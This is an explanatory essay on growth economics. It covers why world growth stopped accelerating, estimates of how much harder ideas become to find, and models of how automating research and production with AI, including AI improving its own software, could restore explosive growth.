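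The theoretical case that AI could cause explosive growth (gross world product growing more than 30% a year) doesn't depend on past growth having risen smoothly. In most of the standard growth models, AI that could do all research and production would have this effect. Karnofsky thinks the case would be somewhat weaker without a historical example of the feedback loop at work, but its premises would be the same.

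Whether growth rose smoothly or in jumps, it used to be far slower than it is now, so its rate has changed greatly before. Either history is therefore also enough to answer people who say AI would have to break a long pattern of constant growth and so demand exceptional evidence. Karnofsky considers this answer a little weaker if it relies on jumps.

Jumps would, however, give less reason to expect AI in particular to speed up growth. If growth accelerated in the past because more people were finding ideas, machines that find ideas should have a similar effect. But if the jumps came from new crops and fuels, we could learn little from them about what more research would do, and the forecast would have to be based on how much machines could add to research and production.

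## Explaining why growth stopped accelerating

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half. Growth in world output also slowed, from 5.0% a year in the 1960s to 3.6% in the 2010s. More than half of that fall comes directly from population growth, which slowed by almost a percentage point over the same period.

Growth in income per person in the leading economies didn't fall the way population growth did. In the United States, income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, a pace Roodman calls remarkably steady. Kremer's simple equation can't explain that. World population more than quadrupled between 1913 and 2019, so Kremer's equation implies that technology should have been improving more than four times as fast by 2019, and that American income growth should have accelerated with it. An explanation of the slowdown therefore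 has to cover both the fall in population growth and the steady growth of income.

### When population left the curve

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) refits von Foerster's curve to population figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plots 1 divided by the population. If growth is hyperbolic, this number falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity, so any departure from hyperbolic growth is easy to see.

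He finds that population grew roughly exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, at about 0.036% a year. Growth then accelerated gently, on a path that would have taken population to infinity in 3130. Around 1700 the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled, and population began to follow a much steeper hyperbola that would have reached infinity in 2030. After 2000 it fell below that curve.

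The end date of 2000 looks too late, even on Yakovenko's own figures. His hyperbola gives about 8.5 billion people and a growth rate above 3% for 2000, when the actual figures were about 6.1 billion and 1.3%. The percentage growth rate had also stopped rising in 1968. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (Nielsen, 2015) ends the last hyperbolic phase in 1950, which fits the growth rates better, but starts it in 1400. The two start dates differ by three centuries, which is unsurprising given how poor the early population figures are.

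Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to fossil fuels, because population and carbon dioxide in the air rose in proportion from then until 2000. But many things grew together after industrialization began, so this correlation can't separate the effect of fuel from that of ideas. He attributes the end of that phase to the length of a human life, since births and deaths limit how fast a population can change. That limit exists, but the world was probably some way from it, since the American population grew by 2.9% a year in the 1820s, well above the world's peak of 2.1%.

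His forecast is less convincing than his dating. He expects population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by 2062, while the UN expects a peak in the mid-2080s. The estimate of 8.30 billion for July 2026 is already above his maximum, although he fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly lower than the UN's. The steep fall comes from the formula he chose to avoid an infinite population. It is nearly symmetrical around 2030, so it produces a decline as rapid as the rise of the late 20th century without using any evidence about births.

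### The demographic transition

The slowdown results from what demographers call the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, and population grows quickly because families still have as many children as before. Birth rates fall later, and growth slows or turns negative. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) cites UN figures of 1.7 for high-income countries as a group, 1.4 for Japan and 1.3 for Italy and Spain.

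This broke the loop because population no longer grew in proportion to output. Output rose nearly ninefold between 1960 and 2019. If all of that increase had gone to supporting more people at 1960 incomes, the population would have grown from 3 billion to about 27 billion. Instead, it grew to 7.6 billion, and average income rose to about three and a half times its 1960 level.

Davidson dates the end of accelerating growth to about 1880 in the leading economies. Before then, more output led to more people, more machines and better technology, which together had increasing returns. Afterwards, it led only to more machines and better technology, which did not have increasing returns by themselves, so growth stopped accelerating.

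The second half of this explanation depends on the value of φ. In Roodman's equation, growth without the population link still accelerates unless φ is below −1.5, as it is in his figure for modern America. Anyone who thinks ideas have become only slightly harder to find therefore needs another explanation for why growth stopped accelerating.

Davidson's account also changes how to interpret Roodman's singularity in 2047. Roodman starts from a model in which society still turns part of any extra output into extra people. His single equation for output has no separate term for population, but it makes growth depend on the size of the economy as if the link between output and population had never broken. Its dates assume that more output still leads to more researchers, so they can't serve as forecasts for a world in which all the researchers are human. The equation also can't predict when machines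 might restore the link, because it treats the link as always present.

### Steady progress from a growing number of researchers

A broken loop explains why growth stopped accelerating, but not why it settled at a steady rate. For that we need the idea production function again, with research effort R in place of the whole population:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

If this rate is to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow by the same percentage each year. The top grows λ times as fast as research effort, and the bottom grows (1 − φ) times as fast as technology. Setting the two equal gives

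growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of R / (1 − φ)

This is semi-endogenous growth, the theory in which long-run technological progress depends on how fast the number of researchers grows.

When φ is below 1, technology's growth rate tends to return to the rate given by the formula. If technology improves faster than that, ideas become harder to find faster than the number of researchers grows, so progress slows; if it improves more slowly, progress speeds up. Doubling the number of researchers once raises the growth rate only temporarily, but leaves technology permanently better than it would have been. Before the transition, the growth rate had no fixed value to return to, because better technology fed more people and so raised the growth of R as well.

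The theory can therefore fit both periods with one equation. Growth accelerated while rising output increased the population, then became roughly steady once population and research grew for other reasons.

### Measuring how much harder ideas have become

The φ of −2.1 for the United States comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The calculation is in the 2017 working paper.

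"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" divides American spending on research and other intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year. Over the same period, the growth of total factor productivity (the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) fell by somewhat less than half. Growth per researcher has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, mostly because the number of researchers rose so much without raising growth.

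If λ is 1, each 1% improvement in technology lowers growth per researcher by (1 − φ)%. Technology improved by about 1.5% a year and growth per researcher fell by about 5.3% a year, so 1 − φ is about 3.4, allowing for rounding. The estimate in the published version is closer to 3.1, which makes φ about −2.1. At that value, if the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, technology improves in the long run by 1% / 3.1, or about 0.3% a year.

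The 0.3% figure is more reliable than the estimate of φ. According to Jones, if duplicated work lowers λ to 3/4, 1 − φ falls to about 2, so φ rises to about −1. But the growth rate depends on the ratio of λ to 1 − φ, which is still a little over a third.

The national figure also conceals large differences between fields. The table uses the 2017 estimates.

| What research improves | Yearly change in growth per researcher | 1 − φ | Long-run progress if researchers increase by 1% a year |
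|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3% |
| Computer chips | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5% |
| Corn yields (lower estimate) | −6.2% | 4.5 | 0.2% |
| Sales of firms followed for three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9% |

Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Yet chips have the smallest value of 1 − φ in the table, meaning that each percentage point of improvement made the next only slightly harder. Growth per researcher fell quickly because these small increases in difficulty accumulated as chips improved by 35% a year. Research in some fields even becomes easier for a time. By two measures, the productivity of cancer research rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it declined.

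### Why research could outpace population

In his second equation, Kremer assumed that population growth of 1% produces technological progress of 2% a year. The American estimate implies only about 0.3% from the same growth in researchers. Much of this sixfold difference arises because Kremer divided progress by population growth, while the American estimate divides it by the growth of research effort, which was several times faster.

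American research effort grew 23-fold while the population grew less than threefold, because a rising share of people went into research. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, also credits better education and a better match between people's talents and their jobs. He concludes that these gains have kept American growth well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* reproduces a comment by Leopold Aschenbrenner that attributes 1.7 percentage points of the 2% yearly growth since the 1950s to such temporary sources. The remaining 0.3 points are about what 1% population growth would support.

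None of these increases can continue indefinitely. People can't spend their whole lives at school, and the share of people doing research can't exceed 100%. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. If a country with a constant population started with 5% of its workers in research and doubled that share every 13 years, it would have 80% of them in research after 52 years and could not double the share again.

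Such gains may continue for decades. Jones points to talented people in China and India who never had the chance to do research, and to women who were kept from becoming inventors by barriers. Bringing them into research would raise growth for a time and leave the world richer, but it could happen only once. Davidson thinks a long stagnation is highly plausible as population growth slows.

### What a shrinking population would do

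Most growth models assume that population is constant or rising, but Jones asks what happens if it falls. The next table applies his equation with λ = 1 and 1 − φ = 3.1, starting from technological progress of 1% a year.

| Research effort | Progress after 50 years | Progress after 100 years | Technology after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 4.3% a year | 1.33% | 1.38% | 3.6 times today's |
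| Grows by 1% a year | 0.55% | 0.43% | 1.8 times |
| Stays constant | 0.39% | 0.24% | 1.6 times |
| Shrinks by 1% a year | 0.27% | 0.12% | 1.4 times |

Whether the population is constant or shrinking makes little difference to technology in the first century, but a large one in the long run. A constant number of researchers improves technology without limit, though more and more slowly. If the number of researchers instead shrinks by 1% a year, all their future research adds up to only 100 years of work at today's level. Technology can then never exceed about 1.6 times its present level, which a constant number of researchers would reach in a century.

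Jones calculates that income per person would level off at 60% to 90% above today's level, with the 90% figure assuming a λ of 3/4. Even if φ were 1, meaning that ideas did not get harder to find, income per person would level off at 170% above today's level. He uses the name "Empty Planet" for this outcome, in which living standards stop rising while the population shrinks towards zero.

Jones's model also lets society choose how many children to have. Policies that raise births can restore lasting growth of both population and income, but not if society waits too long. Jones acknowledges that lasting growth might also be possible if groups with large families come to make up more of the population. Ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, for example, have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades.

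### Newer evidence on research productivity

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute Bloom and colleagues' interpretation of the American figures. Bloom and colleagues infer the number of new ideas from economic growth, so anything else that lowers growth looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues instead count patents, using records of American firms from 1977 to 2021.

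Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose over most of that period. They fell among firms listed on the stock market, which may explain why earlier researchers found a decline, but widely cited and breakthrough patents per dollar rose even there. Within a firm, 1% more research spending went with 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more at the end. Firms whose patents grew faster also raised their sales per worker faster, and this relationship didn't weaken. The growth that firms' own patents don't explain declined, particularly after 2002.

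These results are good evidence against the simplest explanation, that laboratories find less and less. They are weaker evidence about the value of φ, because the rise from 0.26 to 0.48 measures how patents respond when one firm spends more, which is closer to λ than to φ. Bloom and colleagues also define an idea as a fixed percentage improvement in productivity, and remark that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. More patents per dollar and less growth per researcher are compatible if each patent adds less to the whole economy, for example because other firms learn less from it. Fort and colleagues suggest this possibility themselves.

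The loop between people and ideas depends on how much growth an extra researcher brings. But if regulation or weak competition limits how much inventions raise output, a government could remove the obstacle and growth would recover without more researchers. *Asterisk*'s "Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find" similarly argues that ideas may have become harder to sell.

### Other explanations and how to tell them apart

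Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income growth held steady. This would be a serious problem for models in which population drives technological progress if Americans used only American ideas, but they also use ideas from the rest of the world. World population grew faster after 1913 (about 1.4% a year) than between 1820 and 1913 (about 0.6%). The rising share of people who work in research helps to explain the rest.

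However, this reply requires research effort to have grown very fast. If 1% more researchers a year brings 0.3% progress, and technology accounted for all of the 1.7% growth in income, research effort must have grown by about 5% a year, or more than a hundredfold between 1820 and 1913. That is possible because research started from very little, but the American series begins only in the 1930s, so the theory's explanation for the first century of steady growth is largely untested.

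Another possibility is that φ equals 1, so a constant number of researchers gives constant growth. The 23-fold rise in research effort should then have raised growth about 23-fold. Defenders of this view reply that the economy now makes more kinds of product, so the number of researchers per product has not risen. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at individual products and firms, and found that growth per researcher was falling there too. The defenders' reply works only if research on entirely new products has hardly grown, which Bloom and colleagues think unlikely.

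Technology may instead be running out of easy gains, so that extra researchers achieve little. This would reconcile Roodman's long-run and modern estimates of φ. But ideas can run out in one area without running out everywhere. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, sorted 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. Individual topics typically rose, peaked and declined while total research output kept growing. Articles are a weak measure of progress, but the pattern shows how new topics can sustain a field as older ones decline.

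These explanations differ in what they predict when research effort changes.

| Explanation | If research effort stops growing | If research effort grows much faster |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers are the limit, with φ steady and below 1 | Progress fades over decades | Progress speeds up and settles at a higher rate |
| φ equals 1 | Progress continues at a constant rate | Progress keeps accelerating |
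| Easy gains are running out | Progress fades sooner | Progress barely improves |
| Obstacles keep ideas from raising output | Fewer new ideas, and growth that depends on the obstacles | Many more ideas but little more growth |

Research effort has kept growing even though population growth has halved, so nobody has observed the case in the middle column for the world as a whole. A shrinking country such as Japan is a poor test, because it can use ideas from elsewhere. Individual fields are a better one. In computer chips, an 18-fold increase in researchers kept progress steady for over forty years, which counts against both a φ of 1 and ideas running out completely. If research effort in a field stayed level for decades and progress remained steady, that would be evidence for a φ of 1.

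Roodman suggests that steady growth is a pause of a century or so. This needs a different test, since a pause could end for reasons outside any of these models. The suggestion would gain support if frontier growth began to accelerate while research effort stayed on its old trend. If growth accelerated only after research effort did, the bottleneck would be a better explanation.

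## Removing the population limit and recalculating growth

Roodman's equation for world output does not include AI, although he names it as the most plausible cause of any great rise in output. To calculate AI's effect on growth, a modeller must decide how AI adds to research effort. It could add many researchers at once, make research effort grow faster every year, or let society buy researchers with its output. These changes have very different effects on growth, though people often confuse them.

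### More researchers, faster growth in research, or research that output pays for

If research effort grows by 4% a year, with λ at 1 and φ at −2.1, the estimate from American data, technology improves by 4% / 3.1, or about 1.3% a year. The table shows how that rate changes if the number of researchers rises tenfold overnight and then goes back to growing by 4% a year. It also shows the effect if research effort instead starts to grow by 50% a year.

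| Years after the change | Technological progress after a tenfold rise in researchers | Technological progress if research effort grows by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.9% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 15.0% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 16.1% |

Hiring ten times as many researchers immediately raises the rate of progress tenfold, but most of the speedup is gone within a decade. Technology ends up about 2.1 times as good as it would have been without the extra researchers.

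Faster growth in research effort has almost no effect in the first year, because there are hardly any extra researchers yet. But as long as research effort keeps growing at 50% a year, the rate of progress climbs towards 50% / 3.1, or 16% a year, and stays there. These rates compound continuously, so 50% a year multiplies research effort by about 150 in a decade. No human population could sustain that growth for long. Computers might, but the 50% is an input to the equation, which doesn't cover how that growth would be produced or funded.

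If output funds research, the growth of research effort depends on output instead of being set by the modeller. Better technology raises output, which funds more researchers, so research effort grows faster than before. The rate of progress can then keep rising instead of settling at a constant rate such as 16%.

### The Duplicator

Holden Karnofsky illustrates this loop with an imaginary machine, the Duplicator, that makes copies of people. In his example, 100 people each produce one unit of output a year. Making one copy takes ten units, and 100 people find enough ideas in a year to raise everyone's productivity by 5%.

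If they spend all their output on copies, the number of people rises by 10% in the first year and productivity by 5%, so output rises by 15.5%. If the yearly gain in productivity is proportional to the number of people, as in Kremer's simple model, output grows by 38% between the tenth and eleventh years, and more than doubles between the fifteenth and sixteenth.

In the example, growth accelerates because the copies find ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output funds more copies. Population growth worked the same way before the demographic transition. With only half of this loop, growth would be constant. Output would grow by 5% every year if the same 100 people had no Duplicator, and by 10% every year if they had the Duplicator but nobody found new ideas.

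Karnofsky acknowledges that the example leaves out the possibility that ideas get harder to find. The Duplicator may also be less useful for research than it looks, because a thousand copies of one scientist might have much the same thoughts, which would bring λ well below 1. Copying many different scientists and letting the copies specialise would reduce this problem.

An AI system that could do everything people do in production and research would have the same economic effect as the Duplicator. Society would pay for computers, robots and electricity instead of copies.

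### Putting machines in the place of people

To see when growth would accelerate, let machines do all the work. Output is

Y = A × K^(1−γ)

where A is technology, K is the stock of machines and γ is again the share of production due to inputs that nobody can increase. Society invests a constant share s of its output in new machines. If we ignore wear, the stock of machines grows at a rate of s × Y / K, which gives

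growth rate of K = s × A / K^γ

A constant share of the machines does research, so machines also replace people in the idea production function:

growth rate of A = k × K^λ / A^(1−φ)

Suppose that both growth rates were constant. The growth rate of K can stay constant only if the top and bottom of its fraction grow equally fast, so technology must grow γ times as fast as the stock of machines. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, λ times the growth of machines must equal (1 − φ) times the growth of technology. Combining the two gives

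λ = γ(1 − φ)

If λ is larger than γ(1 − φ), the stock of machines grows more than fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and both growth rates rise. If λ is smaller, both fall. Growth therefore accelerates when

λ > γ(1 − φ)

This is also the condition for the Malthusian loop, where B was λ − γ(1 − φ) and had to be above zero. The conditions match because people and machines both require output and share a fixed resource. With γ at 1/3, doubling the level of technology allowed eight times as many people to live at the same income. It would also allow eight times as many machines before output per machine fell back to its old level.

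But machines can multiply much faster than people. World population has never grown by more than 2.1% a year. If society invests a fifth of its output and its machines are worth two years' output, the stock of machines grows by 10% a year.

The next table assumes that output is already growing by 10% a year, λ is 1, there is no wear, and technology and machines are growing in the stable proportion that the equations lead to.

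| φ | γ | λ − γ(1 − φ) | Years until output grows by 30% a year | Years until the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 21 | 32 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 27 | 40 |
| −2.1 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 46 | 69 |
| −2.1 | 1/3 | −0.03 | never | never |

With γ at 0.1, growth accelerates at both values of φ. With γ at 1/3 and φ at −2.1, growth falls just short of accelerating, but it slows so gradually that output would still be growing by 9.2% a year a century later.

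The starting growth rate therefore matters more in the first decade than whether growth accelerates. With φ at −2.1 and a starting rate of 10%, growth after ten years would be 11.7% if γ is 0.1 and 9.9% if γ is 1/3. The 10% is an assumption, and the actual rate depends on how much machines cost, how much they produce and what share of its output society invests. In the three accelerating cases, starting at 5% would double the time to the singularity and make the wait for 30% growth two and a half times as long.

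Kremer based his generous estimate of 1/3 for γ on farm rents. Farming is now a small part of most rich economies, so 0.1 is probably closer to the current value. An economy of machines might need more energy, minerals and sites than today's, which would raise γ again.

### Two ways to see why AI would restore the loop

Davidson gives two accounts of why AI could make growth accelerate again. In one, AI is a new kind of labour. He imagines Google announcing robots that can do any job a person can, for less money. The labour force would then be the number of people plus the number of robots, and companies could use output to build more robots. More output would again lead to more labour, as it did before about 1880.

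His other account treats AI as capital, which normally has diminishing returns. If a company keeps buying laptops, each new one adds less, and eventually the company has no one left to use them. AI could replace both the laptop and its user, so buying more of it would keep adding to output.

Only the account of AI as labour depends on the claim that a growing population drove the earlier acceleration. The account of AI as capital is based on models that economists built to explain steady growth since 1900. Davidson changes only how well capital can replace labour in those models.

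### Partial automation

So far machines have done everything. To study partial automation, Davidson uses a model in which people and machines share the work in both production and research. The number of people doesn't respond to output. If α is the share of the work that capital does, growth accelerates when

α / (1 − α) > 1 − φ

He rounds φ to −2, so the left-hand side has to exceed 3. Capital's share of American income is about 0.4, which makes the left-hand side 0.67. For growth to accelerate, capital's share would have to exceed 0.75 in both production and research.

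This helps to answer the common objection that two centuries of automation haven't made growth accelerate. In this model, we shouldn't expect them to have done so, because α has stayed far below the threshold. In 2021, Davidson thought capital's share was unlikely to reach 0.75 within two decades on existing trends, but that it might by 2100.

With full automation, he sets the exponent on capital to 0.9 in both equations and leaves 0.1 for fixed inputs. The left-hand side is then 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, three times what is needed for growth to accelerate. (His text gives 0.9 as the sum of the two exponents, but the result of 9 requires each to be 0.9.) If fixed inputs had a share of 1/3 in both equations, the left-hand side would be only 2, and full automation would not make growth accelerate.

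Davidson doesn't put much weight on the exact threshold of 0.75, because it comes from an equation in which people and machines can replace each other only to a fixed degree. More general equations include an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, scarce labour limits output however many machines there are, but if it is above 1, adding machines can raise output without limit even with a fixed number of workers. The outcome then depends on where the elasticity is above 1.

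If machines can replace people in research but not in production, doubling the level of technology doubles what the workforce produces, so society can afford twice as many research machines. With λ at 1, progress then accelerates only if φ is above 0. At the American estimate of −2.1, maintaining the rate of progress would take 8.6 times as many research machines, so progress slows. If the human workforce grows by 1% a year, technology eventually improves by only about 0.5% a year. This is a problem for Scott Alexander's version of the argument, in which AI researchers are enough to restart accelerating growth. With the American estimate of φ, growth accelerates only if machines also take over production.

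Suppose that machines can replace people in production but not in research. If γ is 0.1, output grows ten times as fast as technology, as it did in Roodman's equation. Technological progress of 1.3% a year would then support output growth of 13% a year, but growth would not accelerate, because technological progress would still be limited by human researchers. If γ is 1/3, output would grow by only 3.9% a year.

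A little automation raises growth somewhat, but most of the effect comes as automation nears completion. One model Davidson uses has steady technological progress and a constant number of workers. In the table, the initial shares are 0.4 for capital, 0.5 for labour and 0.1 for land, and machines improve by 1.5% a year.

| Share of labour's tasks that machines take over | Growth of output as a multiple of technological progress | Growth of output |
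|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 1.0% |
| Half | 1.9 | 2.8% |
| Four-fifths | 4 | 6.0% |
| All | 9 | 13.5% |

Automating the last fifth of the tasks adds more to growth than automating the first four-fifths. The multiple is 9 rather than 10 because technology in this model improves only the machines. Robin Hanson got a larger effect in 2001 by assuming that computers' productivity would double every two years. Davidson reports that in Hanson's model, replacing all labour with computers raises growth from 4.3% to 45% a year.

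In a model by the economist William Nordhaus with no fixed input, machines that can readily replace people make the growth rate itself grow exponentially. The growth rate eventually passes any given level, but output is finite at every date. An equation without a singularity can therefore still produce a forecast of explosive growth.

Davidson puts most weight on a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which the economy consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. Automating one batch of tasks raises growth for a time. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year keeps growth higher for as long as that continues, and automating a rising fraction makes growth accelerate. The model assumes that displaced workers move at once to the remaining tasks, so it probably overstates the gain. He concludes that explosive growth would require very rapid automation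 across production, research and the adoption of new technology, but not machines that match people at everything.

### AI that improves AI software

A narrower loop could start before robots take over factories. If AI systems did the work of AI researchers, they could improve the software that runs them. The same computers could then run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which would improve the software further without anyone having to build more machines.

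Its strength depends on the returns to research, r = λ / (1 − φ). If r is 2, doubling all the research done on a piece of software doubles the software's efficiency twice. For the American economy, r is about 0.3.

Suppose that doubling the efficiency of software doubles the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of computers can run. The growth rate of software is then proportional to S^λ / S^(1−φ), where S is the efficiency of software, so progress accelerates only if λ is greater than 1 − φ, that is, if r is above 1. This is stricter than λ > γ(1 − φ), the condition when output is spent on machines. In that case, if γ is 0.1, doubling the level of technology allows 1,024 times as many machines, whereas doubling the efficiency of software only doubles the number of researchers. Software progress can therefore accelerate only if ideas in the field get harder to find much more slowly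 than in the economy as a whole.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for several kinds of software.

| Field | Measure of research effort | Estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that solve logic problems (SAT solvers) | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
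| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

These estimates are less informative than they look because the researchers had only one average rate of improvement for each field, such as a doubling of efficiency every nine months in computer vision from 2012 to 2022. They combined that rate with a deliberately vague starting assumption about r, centred on 1. For the logic programs, they inferred the rate from a paper's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and from their own assumption that hardware efficiency doubled every two years.

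They had much better data for Stockfish, a chess program, with 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024. They measured research effort by the number of test games that its developers ran. Dividing the yearly growth in efficiency, 55%, by the yearly growth in tests, 23%, gives an r of 2.4. That shortcut works only if both have grown steadily for a long time, and Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. A full statistical model gave an r of 0.83, about a third of that and below the threshold of 1.

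For computer vision, the shortcut gives 1.45, almost the same as the published estimate of 1.44, but one observation isn't enough to detect an error like the one in chess. If the error were as large, r for computer vision would be about 0.5. Tests also measure computing as much as thought, so the chess result may be a poor guide to what more researchers would achieve.

Erdil and colleagues also question the American estimate of φ used in these calculations. Research effort and productivity rose almost in step after 1948, so 67 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations. They estimate r at 0.25, close to the usual figure, but can't rule out that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity. If λ were zero, none of the increases in research would raise growth. Erdil and colleagues think these data alone don't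 justify the belief that more researchers drove American productivity.

### Forethought's estimate for an AI company

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) modelled what would happen after AI took over all AI research at one company. They define this as replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. This raises the company's thinking power 900-fold while its stock of computers stays the same.

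They start from the estimate for computer vision and adjust it five times.

| Step | Middle estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count gains in ability as well as in efficiency | 2.8 |
| Add improvements that developers make after the main training | 4 |
| Remove the help that researchers got from more computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Remove the easy gains that came with each larger scale of hardware | 1.7 |
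| Allow for easy gains running out by 2030 | 1.2 |

Each adjustment is a judgement, and these judgements can change the conclusion. Davidson and Houlden spread the probability for r evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 0.4 and 3.6. This puts about 58% of the probability above 1, which is the basis for their 60% chance that progress would speed up. Without the doubling for gains in ability, the same later steps would have given a middle estimate for r of about 0.6 and a chance of speeding up of about 27%.

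Fixed computing power limits progress because AI researchers need computers for experiments as well as for thinking. In the model's middle case, research depends equally on thinking and experiments. Thirty times the thinking speed multiplies the rate of progress by the square root of 30, or 5.5. Thirty times as many researchers multiply it by only 2.8, because they also duplicate one another's work. Together, these increases make progress 15 times as fast. If thinking were the only input, the same formula would make it about 230 times as fast.

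Surveys of AI researchers gave speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements. They also assume that extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments, though less and less efficiently. If it can't, the speed-up has a ceiling however many AI systems do the research.

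Software can't improve forever either. In the model, its limit lies between 6 and 16 factors of ten beyond the starting point, and r falls steadily to zero as software approaches that limit. Four of those factors come from comparing the computing needed to train such an AI with a rough estimate of what a human brain uses over a lifetime of learning. The rest come from guesses about how much better a learner could be than a brain.

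### What produces the headline figures

Davidson and Houlden measure the result in years of AI progress at recent rates. About three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, for example. They assume that half of recent progress came from better software and half from more computing power. If computing power stays fixed, software must therefore improve six times as fast as it has recently to produce three years of AI progress in one year.

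Their range for the initial speed-up already implies a 60% chance of reaching a sixfold speed-up. The table compares the model's results with the chances if the loop had no further effect and software kept its initial speed.

| Result | Speed-up in software needed | Chance from the initial speed-up alone | Chance in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years of AI progress in 1 year | 6 times | 60% | about 60% |
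| 10 years in 1 year | 20 times | 17% | about 20% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 18 times | 21% | about 40% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 60 times | 0% | about 10% |

The results for a full year therefore come almost entirely from the assumed initial speed-up. The loop makes a clear difference only to short bursts. It is weak in the middle case because, even if r stayed at 1.2, software would have to improve a thousandfold before progress became 41% faster, and r falls below 1 after one-sixth of the distance to the limit.

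The yearly figures therefore depend more on the surveys and the assumption about experiments than on the disputed estimates of r. The value of r has more effect on how long rapid progress lasts. According to Davidson and Houlden, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that the loop would improve software more than tenfold, although Erdil helped produce the computer vision estimate that the Forethought calculation starts from.

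### From better AI to faster technological progress

Several years of AI progress in one year would give the world much better AI, but that isn't the same as several years of progress in medicine, energy or farming. The idea production function gives a rough estimate of how much research a wider speed-up would take.

At 1.3% a year, technology becomes 3.6 times as good in a century. Research effort grows 55-fold over that century, and the total work done equals 1,340 years of research at today's level. With λ at 1 and φ at −2.1, making the same progress in a decade would take an average of 134 times today's research effort.

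If research depended equally on thinking and on laboratories, and the number of laboratories didn't change, thinking power would have to rise by a factor of 134 squared, or about 18,000. AI might supply that much thought if computers became cheap and plentiful enough. Even then, technology would improve by about 14% a year, so output would grow by more than 30% a year only if the machines used in production also multiplied quickly.

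## Finding what would limit growth instead

If machines could do most of the world's thinking, the scarce inputs might be laboratories, electricity or people in the jobs that machines still couldn't do. Some limits cap the level of output, so growth eventually stops, while others cap the growth rate, so the economy can keep expanding but can't exceed a certain rate. If output could never exceed a hundred times its present level, an economy growing by 30% a year would reach that cap in less than 18 years, so there could still be a period of explosive growth first. If growth were instead limited to 5% a year, output would pass a hundred times its present level after about 94 years, but growth would never be explosive.

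### Weak links

A weak link is a task that other tasks cannot replace and that holds down total output when it improves slowly. Weak links are central to the model Davidson relies on most, which Aghion, Jones and Jones developed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). The model builds on the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that fast-improving industries, such as farming, often become a smaller part of the economy because their prices fall and people spend more of their income on things that are harder to improve.

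In the model, total output depends on many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. When it is 0.5, the formula is simple:

total output = 1 / (average of 1/X over all tasks)

X is the amount of each task that people or machines complete. Suppose people do every task and complete one unit of each, so total output is 1. Machines then take over nine-tenths of the tasks and complete them in unlimited amounts. 1/X falls to zero for those tasks and stays at 1 for the remaining tenth, so the average of 1/X is 0.1 and output rises only tenfold. If people keep a hundredth of the tasks instead, output rises a hundredfold.

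In this calculation, the displaced workers stay idle. If they all move to the remaining tenth of tasks, each of those tasks gets ten times as many workers and X rises to 10. The average of 1/X is then 0.01, so output rises a hundredfold. The table also includes results for a lower elasticity of 0.3.

| Share of tasks left to people | Elasticity 0.5, displaced workers idle | Elasticity 0.5, all workers move | Elasticity 0.3, displaced workers idle | Elasticity 0.3, all workers move |
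|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| A hundredth | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

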